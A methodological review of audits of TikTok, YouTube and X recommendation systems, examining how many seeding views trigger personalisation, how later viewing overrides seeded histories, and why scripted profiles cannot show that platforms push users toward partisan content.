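Aarne describes a Wall Street Journal audit in which one account watched videos with tags such as "depression" or "sad" twice and all others once. After 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93% of the videos in its feed were about depression. That is less than ten seconds per video, which is surprisingly short for an account that watched every video at least once. The newspaper did not publish a detailed description of its experiments, so it is hard to check how it arrived at these figures.

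Aarne ran similar accounts in Finland in November 2021, four months after the newspaper published its findings, and saw little or no personalisation. Most of the accounts had assigned interests, including frisbee golf, school, cooking and politics. They watched matching videos twice and skipped the rest. Aarne compared them with accounts that watched every video once.

Some of these results are more informative than others, because an account can respond only to matching videos that TikTok shows it. One politics account watched only about ten of its roughly 6,000 videos twice (0.17%), so its feed may have stayed the same because the account had given TikTok little sign of an interest. The school account is much better evidence, because it watched roughly 350 of some 10,000 videos twice (about 3.5%) and still received no clearly larger share of school videos than the comparison accounts.

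Aarne also copied the newspaper's depression account as closely as possible, using a connection through Atlanta. TikTok required an American phone number, so Aarne had to browse without logging in. In a single session of nearly six hours, TikTok showed two videos about depression, the first after about 700 videos. The newspaper's account was already seeing a lot of this material by video 224. The copy therefore shows that TikTok was offering less of it to one new viewer, but it is weak evidence of how TikTok would have responded to a viewer who found some.

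Aarne concludes that TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the newspaper. This is plausible, because the company announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness. But the accounts in Finland also differed from the newspaper's in country and language. They watched for hours at a stretch, and many shared an internet address. Aarne suggests that TikTok might limit how many videos on one subject it shows per session, in which case shorter sessions could have produced a different result.

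Boeker and Urman ran their accounts in the summer of 2021, around the time the newspaper published its investigation. They ran the accounts in pairs on the same computer. One account liked selected posts, followed their creators or watched the posts for longer, while the other only scrolled. A typical pair went through about 90 posts per run, twice a day for 20 runs, or about 1,800 posts in all. When both accounts only scrolled, about 70% of the posts in their feeds still differed.

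Boeker and Urman then fitted a straight line to the differences between the feeds over time. The slope shows how quickly the feeds diverged on average, but a straight line cannot show when personalisation began. They also smoothed out sudden drops in the differences, which they attributed to software updates. This may have been justified, but it could also hide a real change in how TikTok responded to an account.

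Boeker and Urman's results also depended on the number of posts per run. With about 90 posts, liking made the feeds diverge faster than in pairs that only scrolled, but with about 150 it did not. They suggest that TikTok tries to infer interests even from an account that only scrolls, and that this effect grows with longer scrolling. If so, the control account's feed also becomes personalised, and the trained account's feed has to change more before anyone can detect a difference.

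### The turn after 1,000 videos

Mosnar and colleagues found that liking videos with certain hashtags made such videos rarer in the feed until about the thousandth video, and more common after that. They suggest that TikTok first responds to likes by trying out a wider range of subjects (exploration) and later uses what it has learned (exploitation).

An auditor who stopped after 250 videos would have concluded that liking a subject makes videos about it appear less often. The 1,000 videos viewed by the turning point include ones the account did not like. About 36% matched the hashtags, so an account would have liked roughly 360 by then.

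There are good reasons to doubt that 1,000 is a general threshold. In the published design, each account went through four runs of 250 videos, or 1,000 in all, so it is unclear how many videos preceded the later rise. Only a few accounts tested liking by hashtag. Most importantly, the recommender may have ignored the likes, which were missing from TikTok's records for most of the accounts. In that case, the fall and rise would have some other cause, such as a change in the videos available that week. Repeating the experiment in the mobile app, where likes appear in the records, would help settle this.

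The share of a feed that can become personalised also affects when an auditor concludes that personalisation has begun. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues labelled each video in real users' feeds as exploiting a known interest or exploring a new one. Mosnar and colleagues report that only about 30–50% of the videos fitted the users' interests. If that is typical, an auditor who waits for matching videos to fill most of the feed may never report any personalisation.

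In the same study, the quarter of users whose feeds best fitted their interests watched an average of 93% of each video, compared with 84% for the quarter whose feeds fitted worst. Longer viewing may have helped TikTok learn what people liked, but people also watch more of a video when it suits them.

### Accounts trained for an election

Ibrahim and colleagues seeded each trained account with by far the most videos of any of the TikTok audits. From April to November 2024 they created 21 new accounts a week. Nine watched up to 400 videos favourable to the Democrats or critical of the Republicans, and nine watched up to 400 favourable to the Republicans or critical of the Democrats. Each group of nine had three accounts in each of New York, Texas and Georgia. The remaining three accounts, all in Georgia, were not seeded. After a day of seeding, the trained accounts spent six days on the For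 You page, watching ten videos at a time and pausing for an hour between batches.

Some accounts failed or were caught by TikTok's bot detection, leaving 323 of 567 runs for analysis. To find political videos, the researchers gave transcripts to three language models and took the majority answer. Transcripts were available for about 23% of the distinct videos. A sample of videos without transcripts had similar proportions of each party's material.

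The share of political videos jumped as soon as seeding ended. It then fell as the accounts watched more, but stayed above the level in unseeded accounts. Because the jump was already present at the first measurement, the onset could have come anywhere between one video and 400. The later decline is evidence that the effect of even very heavy seeding can shrink within days.

Pecher and colleagues' accounts watched only 25 political videos before the measurement began, yet politics kept filling most of their feeds for much of the next 15 days. One likely reason is that the accounts went on liking and bookmarking every matching video. If Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched whatever came up in their feeds, each unrelated video would have weakened the original signal. The two audits took place a year apart and classified videos differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but what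 an account does after seeding may matter more than whether it starts with 25 videos or 400.

Given the same dose, Republican accounts also received about 11.8% more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. If the researchers had defined onset as a fixed share of matching videos, Republican accounts would probably have reached it sooner. But Pecher and colleagues found that accounts on both sides of US politics received similar numbers of matching videos in September 2025. TikTok, its users or the news may have changed in the meantime, so a difference between parties measured in one election year may not persist.

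Audits of other platforms offer fewer usable counts. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of YouTube Shorts by Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, which found that recommendations quickly moved from political subjects towards entertainment. They also cite a 2025 audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, in which new accounts received more right-leaning posts, while established accounts received mostly posts from their own side. On X, however, an account usually starts by following people, as Morosini and colleagues' accounts did, so the number of posts it has viewed measures only part of the training it has received. Mosnar and colleagues, citing a 2024 review of the field, say that there had been no audits of Instagram.

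### One dose, four topics

Pecher and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that onset depends on the topic, because they gave the same dose to accounts with different interests. Their 68 TikTok accounts formed three groups:

- Cooking and a disputed topic: 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos, then 25 on flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics.
- Disputed topic only: 32 accounts watched 25 videos on one of the same four topics.
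- Both sides of politics: 4 accounts watched 25 left-leaning and 25 right-leaning videos about US politics.

In each of the two larger groups, each side of each topic had four accounts. After seeding, GPT-4.1 chose which videos in the feed each account would watch, like and bookmark. In the larger groups, it also chose every cooking video, even for accounts that had watched no cooking videos during seeding. The larger groups ran for 15 days in September 2025, and the third ran for nine days in January 2026.

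The accounts with only a disputed topic allow the best comparison. For each topic, the table shows how many on-topic videos TikTok recommended to the eight accounts, and how popular Pecher and colleagues estimated the topic to be, based on its ten most common hashtags.

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | Average per account per day | Hashtag total, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | 31.1 |
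| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | 22.3 |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | 1.2 |

Political videos multiplied soon after the first day and grew to roughly 60–80% of the feed, apart from two temporary drops. Cooking videos settled at about a quarter of the feed. Flat-earth videos also became more common at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. The vaccine accounts received a few matching videos early on and then almost none. The eight climate accounts received only six matching videos in total, so at least two accounts received none.

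An appendix gives lower totals: 3,010 videos for US politics, 472 for flat earth, 121 for vaccines and 3 for climate change. The paper does not explain the difference. By the appendix's count, politics made up only 39% of the videos in those accounts' feeds over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with 60–80%. The topics rank in the same order in both sets of figures, and the gaps between topics are very large, so the main conclusion still holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

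For US politics, 25 seeding videos and a short time on the feed were enough to produce a strong match. However, 25 is not the exact number of views needed, because the accounts watched and liked more political videos during the first day of measurement. For climate change, the same number of seeding videos produced almost no match in 15 days. More seeding videos might have worked, or TikTok might restrict such videos in the feed, as it does in search. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only one number of seeding videos.

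It is also possible that the climate accounts' feeds changed in ways the audit did not record. GPT-4.1 sorted videos only into the assigned topic, cooking and everything else, so the audit would have missed an increase in nature documentaries. The audit also did not include accounts without seeding, so some of the 126 vaccine videos may be ones that any new user would have seen. This is a much smaller concern for the 5,117 political videos.

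Differences between the two sides of a topic could be just as large. Accounts that had watched videos debunking the flat earth received an average of only eight flat-earth videos in 15 days, so most of the 735 must have gone to the four accounts that had watched videos promoting it. Those four accounts also received more debunking videos, 53 by the paper's count, than the accounts that had watched debunking videos. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos on vaccines.

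The search terms may be part of the reason. To find debunking videos, the accounts searched for phrases such as "flat earther gets owned" and "astronauts prove earth is round". TikTok may have inferred an interest in comedy or space, whereas videos promoting a flat earth probably form a more distinct category. Moderation may also explain the result for anti-vaccine videos. Whatever the reason, an auditor who tested a number of views on one side of a topic could not assume that the same number would work for the other.

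The four accounts with an interest in both sides of US politics had watched equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning videos and continued to like both. Yet left-leaning videos made up roughly 85% of the political videos in their feeds at the start and 90% at the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events in the United States may have made such videos more common or more popular. If an account had watched only one side, an auditor could easily have mistaken such a difference in supply for a response to the account.

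### Did the script teach TikTok to recommend cooking?

Pecher and colleagues interpret the drift towards cooking as a sign that TikTok moves users from misinformation-related topics to safer ones, but the script's behaviour could also explain it. The script watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video that appeared. An account that was shown few climate videos and many cooking videos would soon have engaged far more with cooking, whatever it had watched during seeding.

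In the accounts that started with both interests, videos matching those interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, Pecher and colleagues had each account watch another 25 videos on its disputed topic. This had little effect, because by then each account had probably liked around a hundred cooking videos in its feed.

Pecher and colleagues also respond to the objection that cooking dominated because it is more popular. They compare US politics with vaccines, but their figures contain a better argument. Flat earth has the lowest hashtag total of the four topics, yet accounts interested in it received about six times as many matching videos as accounts interested in vaccines, which are far more popular by this measure. Popularity, at least as measured by hashtags, therefore cannot explain the order of the topics.

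But hashtag totals are only a rough guide to what TikTok can recommend on a given day. They include videos from many years, and a large share of those about vaccines may date from the pandemic, while people post new videos about US politics every hour. The totals also count videos from both sides of a dispute together. A better measure would count each side's recent videos separately and include only those that TikTok allows in the feed.

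Even a perfect measure of popularity would not answer the objection about the script, because accounts that like every recipe they see may get feeds full of recipes however many climate videos exist. But recipes could not have crowded out vaccine videos in the vaccine accounts' feeds. According to the appendix, only 5% of the videos in those feeds were about cooking, and about 94% were about neither cooking nor vaccines. Vaccine videos were also scarce from the beginning, before the accounts had liked many recipes.

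TikTok responded much more strongly to 25 videos on US politics than to 25 on vaccines or climate change, and the script's bias toward cooking videos does not explain that difference. The later increase in cooking videos is much weaker evidence about the platform, because the script's bias contributed to it. The simplest way to separate the platform's effect from the script's would be to run the accounts again and have them skip cooking videos.

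### Why no single number carries over

The published counts measure different things. Haroon and colleagues' profiles watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, and those in *Empire Amplifier* watched ten for about five minutes each, so both watched for about 50 minutes in total. If YouTube responds to the number of videos, Haroon and colleagues' profiles received ten times as much training, but if it responds to time, the two amounts are equal. On TikTok, the Wall Street Journal's count of 224 videos includes everything in the feed, while Pecher and colleagues' count of 25 includes only videos that matched the account's interest.

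A profile may need a much longer history to change YouTube's sidebar than its homepage, and the sidebar may not change at all. Researchers can record the homepage without playing any videos, but to measure a TikTok feed they have to watch or skip each video, and both actions train the recommender further. A figure such as "25 videos" therefore covers only the training done before measurement began.

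Noise can also affect when personalisation appears to start. In Boeker and Urman's audit, about 70% of posts differed between accounts that behaved identically, which makes the effect of training an account hard to detect. On a surface where identical profiles receive nearly identical recommendations, researchers could detect a much smaller effect, probably after fewer views. If personalisation appears later on the noisier surface, its recommender did not necessarily learn more slowly.

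An auditor choosing the number of training views for a new study should therefore test several numbers on the same platform and surface, with the same script. The test has to cover every topic and both sides of each, because the 25 videos that worked for US politics would have failed for climate change. It should also take place shortly before the main audit, since only a few months separated the Wall Street Journal's 93% from the nearly unchanged feeds that Aarne recorded in Finland.

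## How later viewing overrides the seeded history

A profile's history keeps growing after seeding ends, because YouTube adds each video the profile opens while following a trail of sidebar recommendations. Suppose a profile watches 32 seeding videos, opens a start video and then follows nine recommendations. By the tenth list of recommendations, it has watched 42 videos, nine of which YouTube suggested.

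Several experiments suggest that YouTube gives the most recent videos much more weight than earlier ones, an effect called recency bias. An audit meant to measure the influence of a seeded viewpoint may therefore mostly measure the influence of the last few videos, even though the seeding set still makes up three-quarters of the history.

### One start video against 32 seeding videos

Chandio and colleagues tested this by pairing their fringe and mainstream seeding sets with each of two start videos, a fringe one with 7,100 views and a mainstream one with 3.8 million. The start videos covered different subjects from each other and from the seeding sets. They collected eight recommendation trees for each of the four combinations, and used half the trees to measure the effect of changing the seeding set and the other half to measure the effect of changing the start video.

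The table gives the effects with their 95% intervals. As before, a negative effect on similarity means less similar text.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Views, in millions | Variety of channels, in bits | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding set | mainstream start video | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.17) | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.01) |
| Seeding set | fringe start video | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) | −0.04 (−0.27 to 0.19) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |
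| Start video | mainstream seeding set | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.14) | −0.08 (−0.12 to −0.05) |
| Start video | fringe seeding set | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.45) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |

Changing the single start video had an average effect of 2.19 million views, compared with 1.33 million for changing all 32 seeding videos. The variety of channels changed significantly in only one comparison, where profiles with a fringe history received suggestions from fewer channels after a fringe start video than after a mainstream one. Chandio and colleagues suggest this is because few people make videos on that subject. Text similarity changed in every comparison except the one between seeding sets with the mainstream start video.

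The published averages make the ranking less certain. The next table shows the average views, in millions, of the recommended videos for each half of the trees.

| Seeding set and start video | Trees used to compare seeding sets | Trees used to compare start videos |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, mainstream | 7.15 | 10.71 |
| Mainstream, fringe | 4.32 | 7.78 |
| Fringe, mainstream | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Fringe, fringe | 1.80 | 1.72 |

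Changing the start video shifts the average by about three million views in both halves. Changing the seeding set shifts it by 2.2 to 2.5 million in the first half but by about six million in the second. Chandio and colleagues used the second half only to compare start videos. If they had swapped the halves, the seeding set might well have looked more influential. These differences between plain averages are not corrected for noise, but they are large enough to cast doubt on which factor has more influence. It is safer to conclude that one start video can affect popularity about as much as a whole seeding set, which is a serious problem for an auditor who chooses that video casually.

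The start video also changed the subjects that YouTube recommended. Trails from the mainstream video led to celebrity scandals and health, while those from the fringe video led mostly to news, with Fox News contributing the most. An auditor of political content could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which of the two videos the profiles opened. The experiment used only one video of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of popularity from that of the particular videos.

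Recommendations changed even more along the trail. Across all the trees in the study, suggestions averaged 13.7 million views beside the start video and 6.0 million at the tenth level, an effect of 5.86 million (5.04 to 6.67). The variety of channels also fell, by 1.14 bits (1.05 to 1.24). But neither popularity nor variety differed significantly between trails that always took the first suggestion and trails that always took the last.

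Chandio and colleagues regard the change with depth as another possible sign of recency bias. However, some of it could happen even if the platform kept no viewing history. Most of the trails started from a very popular video, and a trail could still lead to less popular videos if each list of suggestions depended only on the video beside it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could open the tenth video of a trail directly in a profile that has watched only the seeding set. If the suggestions beside it were the same as at the end of the trail, the nine videos before it would have made no difference.

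### Switching from far-right to moderate videos

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how long a seeded preference lasts after a viewer's habits change, which they call the recommender's "forgetting time". In early 2023 they took 44 histories with medium or high amounts of far-right viewing and paired each with a randomly chosen centrist history. For each pair, one account watched 30 videos from the far-right history and another watched 120, then both switched to the centrist history for 120 videos. They repeated this up to three times per pair, giving 233 runs and 45,435 views, and recorded the sidebar and homepage at every step.

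Among accounts that switched from far-right to moderate videos after 30 videos, the sidebar became indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's within about 30 moderate videos. The sidebars of accounts that kept watching the far-right history remained almost as partisan as before. The homepage was less partisan to begin with, and its average slant also became roughly neutral after about 30 moderate videos, but it still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90.

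The average slant of the sidebar fell at the same rate whether accounts had first watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history. On the homepage, it fell more slowly after the longer history and was still falling when the experiment ended. After 30 moderate videos, the far-right viewer's history still made up four-fifths of what the long-history accounts had watched, but their sidebars looked moderate.

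Hosseinmardi, the lead author, told Reissman and Gardiner (2024) that the difference reflects the sidebar's closer tie to the video being watched. A simple calculation supports the idea that the current video has a separate role. Suppose that each video in a history counts for a fixed fraction *r* of the one watched after it:

- If the latest video counts as much as the previous 32 combined, *r* is about 0.5. Ten more videos would then reduce the weight of the earlier history to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.
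- If the earlier history takes 30 videos to fade to about 4% of the total, *r* is about 0.9. The latest video would then count for only a tenth of the total.

Chandio and colleagues found that a single video had a strong effect, while another study found a preference that took 30 videos to disappear. One rate of fading cannot produce both results, but a sidebar that combines the current video with a slowly fading history would fit them. The comparison is rough because one study measured popularity and the other politics.

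The homepage probably also gives recent videos extra weight, though less than the sidebar does. If it weighted all videos equally, a far-right history of 30 videos would still account for 25% of the total after 90 moderate videos, and a history of 120 would account for 57%. The average slant moved towards neutral faster than those shares would suggest.

The figure of 30 moderate videos has two main weaknesses as a guide. The accounts watched moderate videos while the researchers recorded the sidebar, so part of the apparent forgetting may reflect what was playing. Researchers could check whether any preference remained by returning to a far-right video after the 30 moderate ones and comparing its sidebar with the one a purely centrist account receives. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube discounts old views by their age in days, an ordinary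 viewer's preference might fade after fewer videos. Auditors usually compress viewing in the same way, so the figure probably applies better to their profiles than to real people.

### Watching a conspiracy theory, then its debunking

A team in Slovakia had tried a similar reversal in March 2021, using stance instead of slant, and described the same 50 runs in two papers. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) reported the sidebar and search results. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022) added the homepage and followed the changes from video to video.

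The team assigned ten accounts to each of five conspiracy theories. Each account watched 40 videos promoting its theory and then 40 debunking it, watching each for up to 30 minutes. After every video it saved the sidebar and then the homepage, and after every second video it ran five searches. The team chose 40 because in earlier tests the effect of watching such videos sometimes appeared after 20 but sometimes took 30 or more.

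The researchers scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, then averaged the top ten. The table shows the scores at the start, after the promoting videos and after the debunking ones.

| Conspiracy theory | Sidebar | Homepage |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10, 0.42, 0.07 | −0.15, 0.03, 0.00 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00, 0.05, −0.15 | −0.23, −0.06, −0.40 |
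| Flat earth | −0.17, −0.06, −0.47 | −0.11, −0.06, −0.38 |
| Moon landing | −0.20, −0.40, −0.42 | −0.15, −0.15, −0.34 |
| Vaccines | −0.10, 0.04, −0.37 | −0.22, −0.26, −0.53 |

Watching 40 videos promoting conspiracy theories raised the average sidebar score modestly, from −0.07 to 0.01, and the rise was statistically significant only for 9/11 and vaccines. Watching 40 debunking videos then lowered the average to −0.27, with significant falls for every theory except the moon landing. Search results barely changed after the promoting videos, and their average score even fell slightly.

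The sidebar's rise of 0.08 and fall of 0.28 are not comparable, because the accounts collected the first two sets of suggestions beside videos promoting the theories and the last set beside videos debunking them. The fall therefore combines the effect of 40 views with the effect of a different video playing. The homepage scores don't have this problem, and they fell significantly for four of the five theories, so the later viewing clearly did affect the recommendations.

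The score also falls when YouTube adds debunking videos, so a lower score does not mean that the profile lost its interest in the theory. On the flat-earth accounts' sidebars, the share of debunking videos rose from 16% to 48% in the second phase. On the 9/11 accounts' homepages, the share of promoting videos rose from 3% to 19% in the first phase, and watching 40 debunking videos lowered it only to 15%. For chemtrails, however, the same share rose from 2% to 10% and then fell to 1%. Auditors should not expect debunking videos to return a profile to a neutral state, since watching them still signals an interest in the subject.

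Srba and colleagues found that, for most of the theories, scores on both surfaces dropped sharply after the first debunking video and changed more slowly afterwards. The 9/11 scores were the main exception. The researchers had expected the scores to change steadily with each video.

The labelling may have exaggerated this drop on the sidebar. People labelled all the suggestions at the beginning and end of the promoting phase and at the end of the debunking phase, and a machine-learning model labelled those that people had not. Of the sidebar videos each labelled, the model classed 56% as debunking and people classed 19%. Just after the switch, the scores began to rely partly on the model again. But the same change in labelling happened early in the promoting phase, when the scores for 9/11 and vaccines stayed fairly close to a straight line, so it probably explains only part of the drop.

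The homepage results depend more on the model, because the researchers did not label homepage videos specifically for the study. In tests, the model recognised only 65% of promoting videos and classed another 17% as debunking. The homepage scores may therefore look better than they should, although this error would affect all phases.

YouTube may add videos about a new interest faster than it removes those about an old one. This would reconcile the sudden response on the homepage with Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding that far-right videos lingered there. The additions would raise a score that counts debunking videos, even while the share of far-right videos still reflected what was left of the old preference.

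### Removing an interest with buttons

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested other ways of undoing a history and kept the same video playing whenever they recorded the sidebar. In August 2022 they ran 140 accounts, of which 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos from alt-right, antitheist, politically left or politically right channels, then repeated one of seven actions 40 times. They assigned five accounts to each combination of channel group and action.

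Watching the 40 videos increased the topic's share of the homepage for all four groups, for example from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for antitheism. On the sidebar, the share rose significantly only for antitheism (26% to 37%) and the political right (12% to 28%). For the political left, it was 41% before and 42% after, presumably because the video that was playing already brought up many left-leaning suggestions.

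The next table shows the percentage change in the topic's share during the second phase, averaged across the four topics.

| Action, repeated 40 times | Change on homepage | Topics with a significant fall on homepage | Change on sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the homepage | +32% | 0 | −2% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | 2 | −1% |
| Dislike videos watched earlier | −45% | 2 | +24% |
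| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% | 3 | −20% |
| Click "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% | 4 | −9% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 | −2% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% | 2 | −17% |

"Not interested" worked best on the homepage. "Don't recommend channel" almost entirely removed the channels it was used on, but other channels on the same topic remained. Deleting the 40 most recent views removed the alt-right and left-wing videos completely, but antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, still more than twice their original share. Auditors who reuse accounts after deleting views may therefore still see effects of the earlier history.

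The row for neutral news is the most relevant to most audits, because a profile following a trail often watches videos unrelated to its seeded viewpoint. Watching forty neutral news videos reduced the topic's share of the homepage by a little over a third, so the seeded interest weakened considerably but remained visible. Refreshing the homepage did not weaken it at all, which suggests that auditors can look at a homepage repeatedly without reducing the effect of the seeded history.

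None of the actions significantly reduced the topic's share of the sidebar. Liu and colleagues conclude that the video currently playing may influence the sidebar more than any of the profile's earlier activity, and that this could explain the large fall Tomlein and colleagues found after the switch to debunking videos.

This explanation is plausible, but the sidebar figures are noisy. With only five accounts per action and topic, a fall had to occur in nearly every account to be significant. Neutral news cut the antitheist share of the sidebar from 28% to 6%, but this fall was not significant. It also does not show in the average, because the alt-right share rose by half, from 4% to 6%. Later viewing may therefore affect the sidebar for some topics even when the same video is playing.

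### Measuring without erasing the history

These results are a reason to record the homepage as soon as seeding ends, before the profile opens a start video. Liu and colleagues collected their recommendations in this order. If an auditor follows a ten-step trail first, the homepage will reflect both the trail and the seeding, and their effects will be hard to separate.

In sidebar tests, trained and control profiles should open the same start videos. If left-leaning profiles start from a left-leaning video and right-leaning profiles from a right-leaning one, their suggestions would probably differ even if YouTube ignored their histories. Using one start video for everyone avoids this but makes the result depend on that video, and running more profiles doesn't help because they all share it. It would be better for researchers to draw perhaps 20 start videos at random from a defined pool. With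 four trained and four control profiles for each video, the audit needs 160 profiles. Researchers can then compare the groups for each start video and see how much the effect varies.

Auditors should also report results at each depth. If a seeded history adds two matching videos to the first list of suggestions and none to the next nine, the average over the whole trail is 0.2 videos per list. Noise could easily hide an average that small, even though the effect on the first list was substantial.

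The first list isolates the effect of the seeded history, because at that point trained and control profiles differ only in their seeding. By the fifth, they have usually watched different recommended videos as well, so the difference between their lists includes the effects of those videos. Later lists are still useful for finding out where a viewer who follows recommendations ends up.

In a long audit, researchers can reseed profiles at fixed intervals or replace them with newly seeded ones. Replacement gives cleaner comparisons because every measurement follows the same amount of seeding. Reseeding needs fewer accounts, but it increases the total amount of seeding and puts the seeded viewpoint back into the recent viewing history, so the control profiles need an equivalent set of videos at the same time. Recording the homepage just before and just after each reseeding would show how much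 of the effect had faded and how much came back.

Reseeding largely failed for Pecher and colleagues' TikTok accounts, which kept liking cooking videos. An auditor should therefore stop a profile from watching competing material before resorting to more frequent reseeding.

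## Separating the platform's effect from the script's

The videos a profile watches after seeding depend on both the platform, which suggests a list, and the script, which picks from it. Suppose a platform ignores watch history and includes two conspiracy videos in the 20 suggestions beside every video. A profile whose script picks at random will watch conspiracy videos about a tenth of the time, while one whose script always picks a conspiracy video will watch nothing else. An auditor who looked only at the second profile's history might conclude that the platform had steered it towards conspiracy videos, although the platform treated both profiles alike.

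### From "shown" to "pushed"

People often cite audits as evidence that a platform pushes its users towards partisan videos. The argument has four premises:

1. The platform showed partisan videos to a profile with a partisan history.
2. It showed fewer to a control profile that had a different history and followed the same script.
3. Real users with that partisan history choose among recommendations much as the script does.
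4. Without the recommendations, those users would have watched fewer partisan videos.

Therefore, the platform pushes those users towards partisan videos.

A well-run audit can establish the first two premises, which show that watch history affects recommendations. The third premise is doubtful because few people accept every suggestion, but researchers can improve on it by making scripts more lifelike. The argument fails at the fourth premise, which even a perfectly lifelike script would leave unsupported. Pushing people towards partisan videos means making them watch more of them than they otherwise would, and an audit that uses only scripted profiles has no record of what anyone would otherwise have watched.

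### What 100,000 profiles received

The audit by Haroon and colleagues is the largest test of the first two premises. After a profile had watched 100 videos from one slant bin, they recorded the first eight recommendations on its homepage. The table gives the journal version's results for the profiles at the two ends of the scale.

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left profiles | Very-right profiles |
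|---|---|---|
| First one comes from the profile's own bin | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First one comes from the profile's side of politics | 77% | 81.7% |
| First eight: share from the profile's own bin | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight: share from the profile's side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight: share from the opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

The homepage clearly reflected the history but was less one-sided. Haroon and colleagues also fitted a line relating the slant of the recommendations to the slant of the seeding videos. A slope of 1 would mean a perfect match. The fitted slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight.

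They conclude that YouTube favours congenial videos most strongly for very-right profiles. But 44.4% of the centre profiles' first recommendations were already right or very right, and only about 25% were left or very left. Compared with the centre profiles, a very-right history added about 37 percentage points to the share from its own side, and a very-left history added about 51. For the first eight recommendations, however, the paper's statistical tests show a larger shift on the right. Which history had the stronger effect therefore depends on how many recommendations the auditor counts.

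Each profile then opened a start video and followed 20 "up next" suggestions. To see whether the trail became more partisan, Haroon and colleagues calculated a ratio for each step *d*:

exposure at step *d* = share of very-right videos at step *d* / share of very-right videos among the start videos

In their 2022 preprint, Haroon and colleagues reported a ratio of 1.37 at the twentieth step for very-right profiles and 1.32 for very-left profiles. The journal version still reports a 37% rise for very-right profiles, but a roughly flat ratio for very-left ones. For very-right profiles, the ratio was highest at the first suggestion, at 1.7, so most of the rise was immediate rather than gradual.

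The ratio also depends on how the researchers chose the start videos. According to the preprint, they drew them evenly from the five bins, so 20% were very right. A ratio of 1.37 therefore means that about 27% of the videos at the twentieth step were very right. If every start video had been very right and the twentieth step had been the same, the ratio would have been 0.27, which would have looked like strong moderation. The start videos are a reasonable common baseline for comparing profiles, but they do not represent what a very-right viewer would have watched.

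The preprint also shows how much of the difference between trails came from the script. Haroon and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative slant distributions of two groups of profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the furthest-right and centre profiles was 0.228 when every profile started from a video in its own bin, and 0.060 when all of them started from a centre video. For the furthest-left profiles, the gap fell from 0.127 to 0.025. Changing the start video therefore removed about three-quarters of the difference on the right and four-fifths on the left. The remaining differences were statistically significant, so history still had some effect.

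The evidence that trails lead to more extreme material is weaker. The average slant of the very-left videos that very-left profiles watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79 over the trail, and the equivalent figure on the right moved from +0.77 to +0.79. The journal version calls these changes statistically significant but too small to matter much. The share of suggestions from channels listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth.

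Over the whole trail, 36.1% of profiles received at least one suggestion from such a channel. The share was 32% for centre profiles and 40% for very-right ones, so even an extreme history added only eight percentage points. The overall share also depends on the length of the trail, since a script that stopped after five videos would have given each profile fewer chances to receive such a suggestion.

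Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles always followed the recommendations, and that the audit shows what would happen if users did the same. Their results support the claim that YouTube responds to a user's political watch history, especially on the homepage, but cannot establish whether the platform leads anyone to watch more partisan videos.

### What the viewer would have watched

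Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to supply a baseline by comparing each rule-following profile with a real viewer. They selected 125 of their recorded histories: 32 centrist ones, and 35, 41 and 17 with low, medium and high amounts of far-right viewing. For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The accounts then separated for another 60 videos:

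- One continued to replay what the real person had watched.
- One always took the first suggestion in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 30 suggestions in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers repeated this up to three times per history, which produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. For each one they calculated:

preference = partisan score of the viewer's path − partisan score of the rule-following path

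A positive number means that the real person watched more right-leaning videos than an account that left the choice to YouTube. For centrist histories, the difference was small. For far-right histories, all three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 in the history increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003. Twenty more would therefore increase it by 0.04 to 0.06, which is substantial on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08.

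Hosseinmardi and colleagues also report a positive constant in their regression for every rule (0.029 for the first sidebar suggestion, 0.016 for a random one and 0.047 for the homepage). They interpret it as confirmation that recommendations have a moderating effect. But as they write the equation, the constant is the predicted gap for a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, and few if any of the 125 histories fit that description. The comparison between groups of histories is better evidence.

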